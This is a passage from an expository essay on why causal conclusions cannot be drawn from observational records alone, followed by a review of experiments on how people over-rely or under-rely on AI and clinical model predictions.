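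Now keep every number and change the story. A lottery decided who got the treatment, and "severe" means that the patient's kidneys were failing two days later. That happened to 400 of the 500 treated patients and 100 of the 500 untreated ones, so the treatment damages kidneys. The overall comparison is now the right one, because the lottery made the two halves alike at the start. The treatment raises the death rate from 18% to 25%. Comparing patients within each group would hide the deaths that the treatment causes through kidney failure. (It would also select on an effect of the treatment, which can create false patterns of its own.)

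A model fitted to these records would give the same four risks and be equally well calibrated under either story. A hospital that adjusted for kidney failure would adopt a treatment that kills seven extra patients in every hundred. In this case a date on the severity record would show which story is true, but dates can't rule out a common cause that nobody recorded.

### Many graphs, one distribution

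The causal graph for the first story has arrows from severity to treatment and from both to death. In the graph for the second, the arrow between severity and treatment is reversed. Both graphs fit the table perfectly, because a graph with an arrow between every pair of quantities and no loops places no restriction on the numbers. There are six such graphs for three quantities, and they all fit the table equally well.

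Graphs with hidden causes add further possibilities. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two worlds in which half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated. In one, the treatment does nothing. The other has four kinds of patient, and a sample of 400 would contain about 100 of each:

- treated patients who recover, and would have recovered anyway
- treated patients who don't recover
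- untreated patients who recover
- untreated patients who don't recover, but would have done so with the treatment

Treating everyone in the second world would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%. Nobody could discover this from the records, because the patients who would benefit never get the treatment.

Records contain no outcomes for treatments that patients didn't receive. From the table alone, we can't rule out that all 500 untreated people would have died with the treatment, or that none would have. If everyone had received it, the death rate could have been anything from 12.5% to 62.5%. If no one had, it could have been anything from 9% to 59%. The treatment might therefore prevent up to 46.5 deaths per 100 patients or cause up to 53.5. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) proves a general version for courses of several treatments.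 If some patients didn't follow a given course, the same data fit different assumptions about what would have happened to them under it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples of the same problem in systems that make repeated decisions. It also shows that, conversely, knowing the effect of every intervention doesn't determine the associations that people will observe.

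Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost any set of causal mechanisms, information from one of the three layers is not enough to answer every question at the higher layers. "Almost any" means that if someone drew the mechanisms at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero.

Only the step from interventions to counterfactuals has exceptions. If one quantity copies another, for instance, experiments reveal everything about what would have happened otherwise. The step from associations to interventions has no exceptions, because for every set of mechanisms there is another that produces the same associations but responds differently to some intervention. When the observed quantities depend on one another at all, the alternative used in the proof has a single hidden cause that drives all of them,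 so that none affects any other.

More data and faster computers don't help, because the missing information isn't in the data. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) finds that, for one family of models, the additional information needed to answer questions about interventions grows with the square of the number of quantities, even with infinitely many observations.

The theorem applies to inference from data without assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues stress in a note that it does not make causal inference impossible. Someone who knows that severity came before treatment, and that nothing else influenced both treatment and death, can take the 17.5% and 30% as correct.

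### What causal discovery can narrow down

Causal discovery means trying to work out parts of the graph from data. Its algorithms look for pairs of quantities that are independent, or that become independent once other quantities are known.

Suppose flu causes fever and fever causes sweating. Among patients with the same temperature, knowing who has flu then gives no further information about who is sweating. The data would show the same pattern if sweating caused fever and fever caused flu, or if fever caused both flu and sweating, so an algorithm can't determine which explanation is right. But suppose flu and malaria are independent in the population and both cause fever. They then become related among patients with fever, as in Berkson's paradox. If there are no hidden causes, no other causal structure among these three quantities produces that pattern, so the algorithm can infer that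 flu and malaria both cause fever.

Discovery therefore usually ends with a set of graphs that imply the same independences, known as a Markov equivalence class. With only two correlated quantities, the set includes a graph for each causal direction. In *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) note that the standard procedures then output "no conclusion".

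Even this much requires two assumptions. Under the Markov assumption, once a quantity's direct causes are known, it is independent of everything except its own effects. Under the faithfulness assumption, every independence in the data comes from a missing arrow rather than from effects that happen to cancel out.

Robins and colleagues illustrate cancellation with smoking. Let X be the number of cigarettes a person smokes, Y a later measure of disease and Z everything that influences both, all on a standard scale. Z raises X by a, X raises Y by b, and Z changes Y directly by c. The correlation between X and Y is then

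$$b + ac$$

With a = 0.9, c = −0.8 and b = 0.72, this is 0.72 − 0.72 = 0. Smoking has a large effect on disease but is uncorrelated with it, so an algorithm that assumes faithfulness would conclude that smoking is harmless.

Some exact cancellations are deliberate, although one would be a remarkable coincidence if the numbers were random. If doctors raise the dose for sicker patients until everyone does about equally well, the dose will be unrelated to the outcome because the drug works. Robins and colleagues point out that researchers rely on faithfulness, the assumption that effects don't cancel exactly, without naming it whenever they drop a variable from a study because its coefficient is small.

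Near-cancellations can hide large effects even when faithfulness holds. If b is 0.74, the correlation is 0.02, and it takes about 10,000 people to distinguish it from zero. If b is 0.722, the correlation is 0.002, and it takes about a million. For any sample size, there is some large effect that produces a correlation too small to detect.

Robins and colleagues prove that when there may be hidden common causes, no test for a causal effect is uniformly consistent, meaning that no single sample size is large enough to keep errors rare in every possible world. A test can still be pointwise consistent, which means that in any one world its errors become as rare as one likes once the sample is large enough. But the sample size it needs depends on the world, and the researcher doesn't know which world she is in. There is also no valid confidence interval for the effect that reliably shrinks as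 the data grow.

According to *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2015), the problem remains even without hidden common causes. Zhang (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, adds that it arises when the order of events is unknown. Zhang shows that stronger forms of faithfulness, which also exclude near-cancellations, restore the guarantee. But Caroline Uhler and colleagues found in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2013) that near-cancellations become common as graphs grow, so the stronger assumption often fails.

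### "No causes in, no causes out"

In 1989 the philosopher Nancy Cartwright summed up the idea that causal conclusions need causal premises in the motto "no causes in, no causes out." Bareinboim and colleagues regard their causal hierarchy theorem as its formal counterpart. *Causal Inference*, a review of three mathematical frameworks by Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), also starts from the position that inferring the consequences of interventions requires assumptions beyond those needed to infer associations.

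Causal discovery algorithms can find causes without being told about any particular one, but they still rely on premises about how causes produce data. These premises can be very general. Some algorithms determine which of two quantities causes the other by assuming a certain form for the equations, for example that random influences are simply added to the effect of the cause. The data can't fully confirm such premises, because an effect that is cancelled out leaves the same records as no effect at all.

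People do learn causes from experience, starting as small children, but that experience includes acting as well as watching. Bareinboim and colleagues cite research in which children test their guesses by intervening. A child who pushes a cup off a table learns the effect of an intervention.

The motto therefore holds for passive records if "causes in" includes general principles, past experiments, an expert's knowledge and what a language model has read. It does not specify how much causal input a method needs, and two lines of research have tried to use very little.

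### Relations that hold everywhere

If one quantity causes another, the relation between them should stay the same when other things change. Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen built a method on this idea in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (2016). The method needs data from several settings, such as hospitals or years. For each set of candidate causes, a program tests whether the outcome depends on that set in the same way in every setting. It then reports only the candidates that appear in every set that passes. With tests at the 5% level, the chance that it reports anything other than a direct cause is at most 5%.

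The guarantee requires that the settings don't change the mechanism that produces the outcome. In its basic form, the method also requires that no hidden cause affects both the outcome and the candidates. It guards against false claims by not naming causes when the evidence is inconclusive. If the settings hardly differ, many sets of candidates will pass, and the program may report no causes.

Martin Arjovsky and colleagues adapted the idea for neural networks in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). One part of the network, φ, turns an input into features, and another part, w, turns the features into a prediction. If R<sup>e</sup> is the average error in setting e, training solves

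$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{such that, given }\phi,\ w\text{ is the best choice in every setting}$$

Invariant Risk Minimization tested its method on pictures of coloured digits with two possible labels. The digit's shape agreed with the label in 75% of the pictures. Its colour agreed in 90% of the pictures in one training setting and 80% in the other, so colour was the better clue in both. But the probability of each label given a red digit differed between the settings, so no single rule for predicting that probability from colour could be the best in both, while a rule based on shape could. In the test pictures, colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time. A model trained in the ordinary way labelled about 17% of them correctly, and one trained with the new method about 67%.

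Fokoué (2026) claims in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* that the method recovers the causal features if the training settings are diverse enough, and that any algorithm with guarantees for new settings must encode causal structure. The proof assumes that every non-causal feature changes its relation to the outcome in some setting. That may be true across all conceivable settings, but an analyst has only a few real ones, and the asthma rule might hold in all of them.

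Later work found more specific failures. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), by Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues, showed that in a simple linear model the method can fail unless there are more training settings than unstable features, and photographs may contain thousands of such features. Pritish Kamath and colleagues reported in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that the simplified version used in practice can choose a rule that isn't invariant, even with unlimited data. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), two of the method's inventors, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, tested it and its rivals on seven image datasets and found that none clearly beat ordinary training when everything was carefully tuned.

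Invariance also rests on a causal assumption. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) examines hospital records that reflect a patient's true physical state only indirectly. Researchers may want to assume that the same state leads to the same outcome at every site because the biology is the same. The paper classifies this assumption as a claim about interventions and proves that the records don't determine how outcomes depend on the hidden state at each site. Pooling records from more sites will not establish that the assumption is true.

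### Agents that cope with every shift

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must know if it performs well after many different changes to its environment. An agent here is anything that makes decisions towards a goal, and its regret is how far its average result falls short of the best possible. They prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. As the regret approaches zero, the model approaches the true one.

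The proof extracts the model from the agent's decisions, and a small example shows how. Suppose an agent must label patients as ill or healthy without examining them, and scores a point for each correct label. It will say "ill" when the probability of illness exceeds 50%. Someone tells the agent that a randomly chosen share q of the patients has just caught the disease from the water supply. If the natural rate of illness is p, the new rate is q + (1 − q)p. An observer raises q step by step and sees the agent switch from "healthy" to "ill" at q = 37.5%. Solving

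$$0.375+0.625\,p=0.5$$

gives p = 20%. The observer then repeats the procedure for a population in which everyone has been made to smoke. The agent now switches at q = 1/6, which gives p = 40%. The observer has learned the rate of illness under the intervention "everyone smokes" purely from the agent's labels. If the agent switches slightly too early or too late, the estimates will be slightly off, which is why a small regret gives an approximate model.

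Richens and Everitt tried this on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden quantities. The recovered graphs had more errors as the agents' regret rose.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must cope with changes to every relevant quantity in the environment, including ones it can't observe, and with random mixtures of these changes.
- The agent learns which change has occurred. This makes the theorem stronger, because an agent that copes without being told could also cope if told.
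- The agent's decision must not affect the environment. Diagnosis qualifies, but treatment doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such decisions but have not proved it.
- The result holds for "almost all" environments, with exceptions for finely balanced ones, much as in the causal hierarchy theorem.

Changes in how cases enter the data do not fit naturally into this framework either, so the theorem does not cover the selection problems that affect many medical datasets.

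Training a large model on enough records won't necessarily produce causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt say that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. Their theorem extends this limit to decisions. If an algorithm has only records of X and Y, and those records don't show which causes the other, it can't guarantee good decisions under all these changes. Unlabelled data from the new environment can help reveal the direction, because if Y causes X and somebody changes Y, the distribution of X shifts too.

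A developer also cannot easily use the theorem to certify a system. Its premise covers a vast range of changes, but any real test covers only a few, and an agent that passes may have learned only the causal relations involved in that test. "Learned" here means only that the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model; there may or may not be anything inside the agent that resembles it.

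### When a prediction is enough

Many decisions need no new causal knowledge. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only the probability of rain, because she already knows what umbrellas do and carrying one won't change the weather. The insurer in the pneumonia example also needed only a prediction. A barometer can help her or a ship's captain predict a storm, but moving its needle won't prevent one.

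Broadbent and Grote (2022), in *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?*, take the barometer as the standard case for demanding causal knowledge before an intervention, and then question the demand. Some epidemiologists want machine learning to work only within a framework of causal inference. Broadbent and Grote consider four possible reasons for such a rule and reject them all:

- By definition, a correct prediction about an intervention is a causal claim. But this places no restriction on how anyone arrives at the prediction.
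- Associations may reflect an underlying causal reality. But philosophers disagree about what causation is, and science shouldn't depend on the outcome of that debate.
- A prediction may be unjustified if nobody can explain it. But medicine relies on some things it doesn't fully understand, such as anaesthesia, because they have a good track record.
- Looking for causes may be the most practical way to find effective interventions. But that is a reason to do it where it works, and no reason to forbid everything else.

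Their verdict on each is "Proceed with caution". They suspect some useful public health measures may look odd and have no obvious explanation, like unfamiliar moves that computers play in chess.

Broadbent and Grote's main example is a model from the AI company DeepMind that predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients. Its developers repeatedly adjusted it to improve its predictions and did not try to find out what causes the injury. Broadbent and Grote say it would have prompted doctors to look more closely in 2.7% of cases. The developers stated that their method finds only associations, but they also said that treatments in the 48 hours before the injury may be effective. Broadbent and Grote find the disclaimer about associations unhelpful, since nobody can plan a treatment without some view of what it will do.

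Broadbent and Grote draw a broader conclusion than the example supports. The model makes the prediction, but the causal knowledge that fluids or a change of medicine can protect kidneys comes from doctors. The model's accuracy also doesn't show whether the alerts save anyone, which is a further causal question. Broadbent and Grote are right that a search without causal theory might find a good intervention, and it would be foolish to ban such searches. But when the search turns up something nobody can explain, somebody has to try it to learn whether it works. They admit that in 2022 they could find no such application to a classic public health problem.

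### Tools and the judgement they need

Causal graphs make assumptions explicit. Once a researcher has drawn one, complete algorithms can determine whether the available data are enough to calculate an effect, and which quantities to adjust for. For the table of 1,000 patients, the researcher would adjust for severity under the first graph but not under the second. The strongest assumptions are the missing arrows, because each one means that one quantity has no direct effect on another. Some problems are also hard to represent in a graph without loops. Broadbent and Grote mention obesity, which may make people avoid exercise and also result from avoiding it. A researcher can separate these two effects by drawing each quantity once for every month or year, but then needs data for each of those periods.

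A negative control tests for confounding by looking for an association where the treatment can't have had an effect. Lisa Jackson and colleagues did this in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006). Vaccinated people over 65 were much less likely to die during the flu season than unvaccinated ones, with a risk ratio of 0.56. But before the season began, when there was no flu to prevent, the ratio was 0.39. Healthier people had evidently been more likely to get vaccinated. The test depends on two judgements from outside the data: that the vaccine couldn't have prevented deaths before the season, and that the same hidden differences between the groups affected deaths in both periods. Even if a negative control shows no association, the original estimate may still be confounded by something that doesn't affect the control.

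Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result away. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a simple measure, the E-value, in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (2017). For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

For a ratio below 1, one first takes the reciprocal. In the first story about the 1,000 patients, the adjusted risk ratio is 17.5/30 = 0.583, whose reciprocal is 1.714, so

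$$E=1.714+\sqrt{1.714\times0.714}=2.82$$

A hidden trait could produce the whole apparent benefit if, for example, it were 2.82 times as common among untreated patients as among treated ones and also multiplied the risk of death by 2.82, beyond the effect of severity. If one of these links is weaker, the other must be stronger. Allowing for chance, the true ratio could be as high as about 0.75, for which the E-value is only 2.0.

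The formula uses only the risk ratio, so it can't show whether such a trait exists. In the table, severe illness was four times as common among treated patients and multiplied the risk of death by five or six. A second confounder that strong, working in the opposite direction, could account for the entire benefit. Someone who knows the ward has to judge whether there might be one. For example, doctors might have withheld the treatment from patients they considered too frail.

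Randomised trials replace the doctors' choice of treatment with a lottery. In graph terms, this removes every arrow that points to the treatment, including arrows from causes nobody has thought of. In the first story, 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients were severe. If a lottery had assigned the same patients, the two shares would typically have differed by about three percentage points.

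Trials have overturned conclusions based on large amounts of data. In the 1990s, observational studies suggested that hormone therapy after the menopause protected women from heart disease. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of more than 16,000 women, found about 29% more coronary disease in women taking a common combination of hormones than in those taking a placebo. The observational data were still useful. In *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments* (2008), Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed one of the earlier studies as though it were a trial, following women from the time they started the therapy. Much of the disagreement between the study and the trial disappeared once they also allowed for the time since menopause and the length of follow-up.

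A trial measures the effect for the people who took part, under the trial's conditions. Applying the result to older patients or a poorer hospital requires the kind of invariance assumption described earlier. People must also decide whether random assignment is ethical, which treatments to compare and which outcomes to count. Patients who drop out can reintroduce selection bias.

Even a perfect trial leaves counterfactual questions open. If half of the patients in each arm survive, the drug may do nothing, or it may save some patients and kill an equal number of others. A larger trial would measure the two survival rates more precisely but would not distinguish these cases. If a treated patient died and her family sues, the court needs evidence about how the drug acts in the body, such as post-mortem findings.

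## How well people judge machine predictions

Most of the checks described so far need records of many cases, but a doctor who receives a prediction for one patient has to decide right away whether to act on it. Her reliance on the model is appropriate if she follows it when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, describe the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, as distrust and avoidance of algorithms, especially after people have seen them make mistakes.

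### Measuring reliance

The most informative experiments record the participant's first answer, the model's advice and the participant's final answer for each case. If the participant already agreed with the model, the final answer is little evidence of reliance. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore counts only disagreements, and measures separately how often people switch to right advice and to wrong advice. For experiments that recorded no first answers, it estimates the switching from a control group that worked without advice. If 40% of people working alone disagree with the model about a case, but only 10% of those who see its advice do, then about three quarters of the people who would have disagreed switched to the model's answer.

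*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) sorts final decisions into four kinds, according to whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. Two rates then determine how well people do. Let a be the share of cases in which the advice is right, F the share of right advice that people follow, and C the share of wrong advice that they replace with the right answer. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=aF+(1-a)\,C$$

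Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a doctor follows 95% of its right advice and corrects half of its errors. Her accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 92.8%, which is lower than the 95% she would get by always following the model. A person has to be more selective about overriding a more accurate model to improve on its accuracy.

When a question has more than two possible answers, a person can reject a machine's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results for 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. People adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

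People can also rely too little on advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 377 participants judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, then saw an AI system's recommendation and could revise their judgement. The system was correct on 76.2% of the images. The participants' accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, less than a third of the improvement they would have made by always following the system. They left their first judgement unchanged 78.6% of the time.

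All these measures judge reliance in hindsight. A doctor who follows a model that is right 95% of the time may be making the best choice available in every case, but an experimenter will count one case in 20 as over-reliance. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) adds that the measures assume the model predicts exactly what the person has to decide. Much medical software does something else, such as finding information or forecasting how an illness might develop.

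### Meehl's broken leg

People who override a model may know something relevant that its inputs leave out. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula based on facts such as age and academic subject gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg, so it would be unreasonable to stick to the formula.

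Meehl's book also reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, and he found hardly any in which the clinicians clearly did better. William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 such comparisons in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinicians in 6% to 16%.

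Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong corrections than right ones. Meehl's example of a justified exception was a broken leg, which would keep someone from going to the cinema even if a formula predicted that they would go. A broken leg is rare, easy to verify and almost decisive. Most of what an expert notices about a case is weaker evidence, and the formula may already include some of it.

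People may have little to add to a model's predictions even when they have information it lacks. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), some participants could see a person's marital status and learned that the model ignored it. But leaving it out had lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%.

Meehl's contest scores predictions against what happened under existing practice, which is a limitation when judging learned models. On the old pneumonia records, a doctor who rated asthma patients as high risk would have scored worse than the neural network, although her rating was the safer guide to whom to admit.

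### When the advice is wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people notice when advice is bad. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. They chose questions that the language model in the study almost always got wrong. Some participants had access to the model, and all could leave any question unanswered.

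In the first two experiments, people withheld 36% and 44% of their answers without the model, and 6% and 3% with access to it. When accuracy earned no money, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without access to 9.2% with it. Some people must have given up answers they would have got right, so the model did more than fill gaps in their knowledge. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 100 when people had access.

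Later experiments paid some participants ten cents for a correct answer and took ten cents for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the first of these experiments, people with access to the model got 17% of questions right and left 2% unanswered, losing about six cents per question, compared with about one cent for people without access. Payment made people consult the model slightly less, on 4.93 of six questions instead of 5.44. When the advice appeared automatically, payment raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%, but people who saw no advice got 27% right.

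Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and someone who has found chatbots right about most things has some reason to trust a chatbot about a film. The experiments measure how far people defer to a fluent answer, but not how often this harms them in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right makes people equally less likely to say "I don't know".

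People don't always catch an AI's errors, even when they can check its answers. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants could look for the answers in a video, but they typically accepted those of a deliberately deceptive AI, and their accuracy fell considerably.

Confidence in their own answers probably explains much of why people trust a chatbot about a turtle but ignore a better judge of age than themselves. Everyone has an impression of how old a face looks, while few people remember the turtle. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that each extra point of initial confidence, on a five-point scale, lowered the odds of switching to conflicting advice by about 42%. Sticking with a confident answer is reasonable for people who know when they are right, but the participants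 in the age experiment were much more confident than they were accurate.

### Explanations and confidence figures

Designers often add explanations to help users spot bad predictions. Cohen and colleagues measured the effects of the prediction and the explanation separately by having 27 people solve visual puzzles in three stages. Working alone, they got 37.0% right. After seeing an AI system's answer they got 49.8% right, and after also seeing an explanation, 48.8%. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation, even though the explanation didn't make them more accurate.

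Two further experiments compared different aids, with 20 people for each. Every participant got ten problems, and the AI's answer was right on six. The problems were either visual puzzles or logic questions from the American law-school admission test.

| Problems and aid | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
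| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Always following the AI | 100% | 0% | 60% |

On the puzzles, people who saw a fluent explanation written by a language model corrected 16.2% of the errors, while people who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 37.5%. The gap is large, but the evidence for it is weak. Across all the aids, the differences in error correction just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI systems, so one group's errors may have been easier to spot.

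On the logic questions, the order reversed. People who saw written explanations were the most accurate, and only they beat the AI's own 60%. The difference in accuracy was large and statistically significant, though the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for error correction, so one of the two may be a copying mistake. A reader can check a verbal argument step by step, but a verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture. Even on the logic questions, people missed more than half of the errors.

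*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written to convince increased reliance mostly when the prediction was wrong, and hardly changed accuracy. Superficial cues can also mislead people. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* describes research by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming in which people took a quick answer as a sign of confidence, even when it wasn't one.

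*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, compared a model's internal confidence with people's confidence in its answers. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no better. The researchers then varied how much doubt the explanations expressed and, for each question, selected the version that matched the model's internal confidence. For all three models tested, this brought people's confidence closer to the true accuracy and made it better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The improvement depends on the model having useful internal confidence, which many models lack, as described earlier.

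Behzad and colleagues tested several numerical aids on 272 people, who guessed whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. The AI was right in 80% of cases. Participants who worked alone scored 78.0%, and those who saw only the AI's prediction scored 79.0%. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy made little difference (79.6%). Showing the AI's confidence in each prediction raised the score to 82.5%, and showing its accuracy for similar people raised it to 81.5%. Both gains over working alone were statistically significant, but each was less than two extra correct answers out of 40.

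Behzad and colleagues arranged for half of the AI's errors to come with high confidence and a good record on similar people. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who also saw the AI's confidence had 2.8 times the odds of following such an error, and those who saw its record on similar people had 1.9 times the odds. When the AI was wrong but these figures were low, seeing the confidence reduced the odds of following it by about 40%, and seeing the record reduced them by about 45%. People evidently used the figures sensibly, so they were misled when the figures were high for a wrong prediction.

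*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) presents the same experiment to doctors and claims that the local record was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The original tables don't support this. People with the local record followed confident errors more often than people who saw only the prediction. They did so less often than people who saw the AI's confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant.

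An overall accuracy figure can still help when the model is much better than its user. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), people trying to recognise computer-generated faces did better when they knew how accurate the AI was. They agreed with a 90% accurate system less often when the experimenters falsely described it as 60% accurate. But even when they knew the true figure, they were right only 65% of the time, although copying the system's answers would have made them right about 90% of the time.

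### Doctors and other professionals

Most of these participants were laypeople working online, but Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians in a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. The clinicians read written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions without. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased. One rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older.

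Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises the results. Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they used a normal model with explanations, and fell 11.3 points below it when they used a biased model without explanations. Explanations that highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray should have exposed the bias, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians saw them, which was not significantly better than without explanations.

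An average can hide this harm. Based on the two groups that saw explanations, a hospital could give biased advice on almost a third of its patients and leave the average unchanged, because the losses (0.33 × 9.1) would roughly cancel the gains (0.67 × 4.4). AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that average gains can mask rare but severe failures in medicine, aviation and nuclear power.

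Specialists may not benefit from explanations either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

Written cases leave out time pressure, responsibility and real patients, and field studies are scarcer. In the best known recent one, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Robert Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a language model that checked their notes and alerted them when it found a likely problem. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among these clinicians. However, patients' own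 reports of recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups, and OpenAI, which made the model, took part in the study.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors may lose skill over time when they work with AI, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, they also became worse judges of the AI's output.

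People at work also consider whether relying on AI will make them look less competent, which has nothing to do with whether its advice is right. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers on an online job platform accepted about 14% fewer AI recommendations when a personnel evaluator could see how often they accepted them.

### Judging a whole model

Deciding whether to use a model takes different evidence from deciding whether to follow one of its predictions. A hospital that knows a model is 90% accurate still doesn't know which predictions are wrong. Conversely, a doctor who sees a few predictions learns little about the model. A model that is 80% accurate will make at most two errors in 20 cases about one time in five, and so appear at least 90% accurate. A few hundred cases would distinguish 80% from 90% accuracy, but few people keep a tally of that many in their heads.

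Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that users need to know a model's "error boundary", the conditions under which it fails. Explanations might reveal this boundary, and Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the classifiers relied on a shortcut that the researchers had planted.

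Participants who saw no explanations gave these faulty classifiers a median rating of 4. Each of three kinds of explanation lowered the median to 3, the middle of the scale, so participants were more doubtful but didn't reject the model. They rejected it, with a median of 2, only when they were warned about possible shortcuts and also saw concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a named feature. Someone must already suspect a feature to name it. The doctors who explained the asthma rule had an easier task, because a program had written the rule out for them.

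People therefore miss the error partly because of how the predictions are presented. Someone who sees a predicted risk of 5% for a single pneumonia patient has no reason to object, and the pattern becomes visible only when somebody compares the predictions for patients with asthma.

### Teams compared with their best member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, people or AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. Neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference. Results varied greatly between experiments.

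Much of the variation depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. An experiment from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) illustrates both cases. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%.

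Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but part of the pattern follows from the comparison itself. People made the final decision in over 95% of the experiments, so when the AI was much better at the task, almost any override was likely to lower the score. The analysis also predates today's models, which outperform people on more tasks, so human review of individual decisions may now lower accuracy more often.

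### What helps

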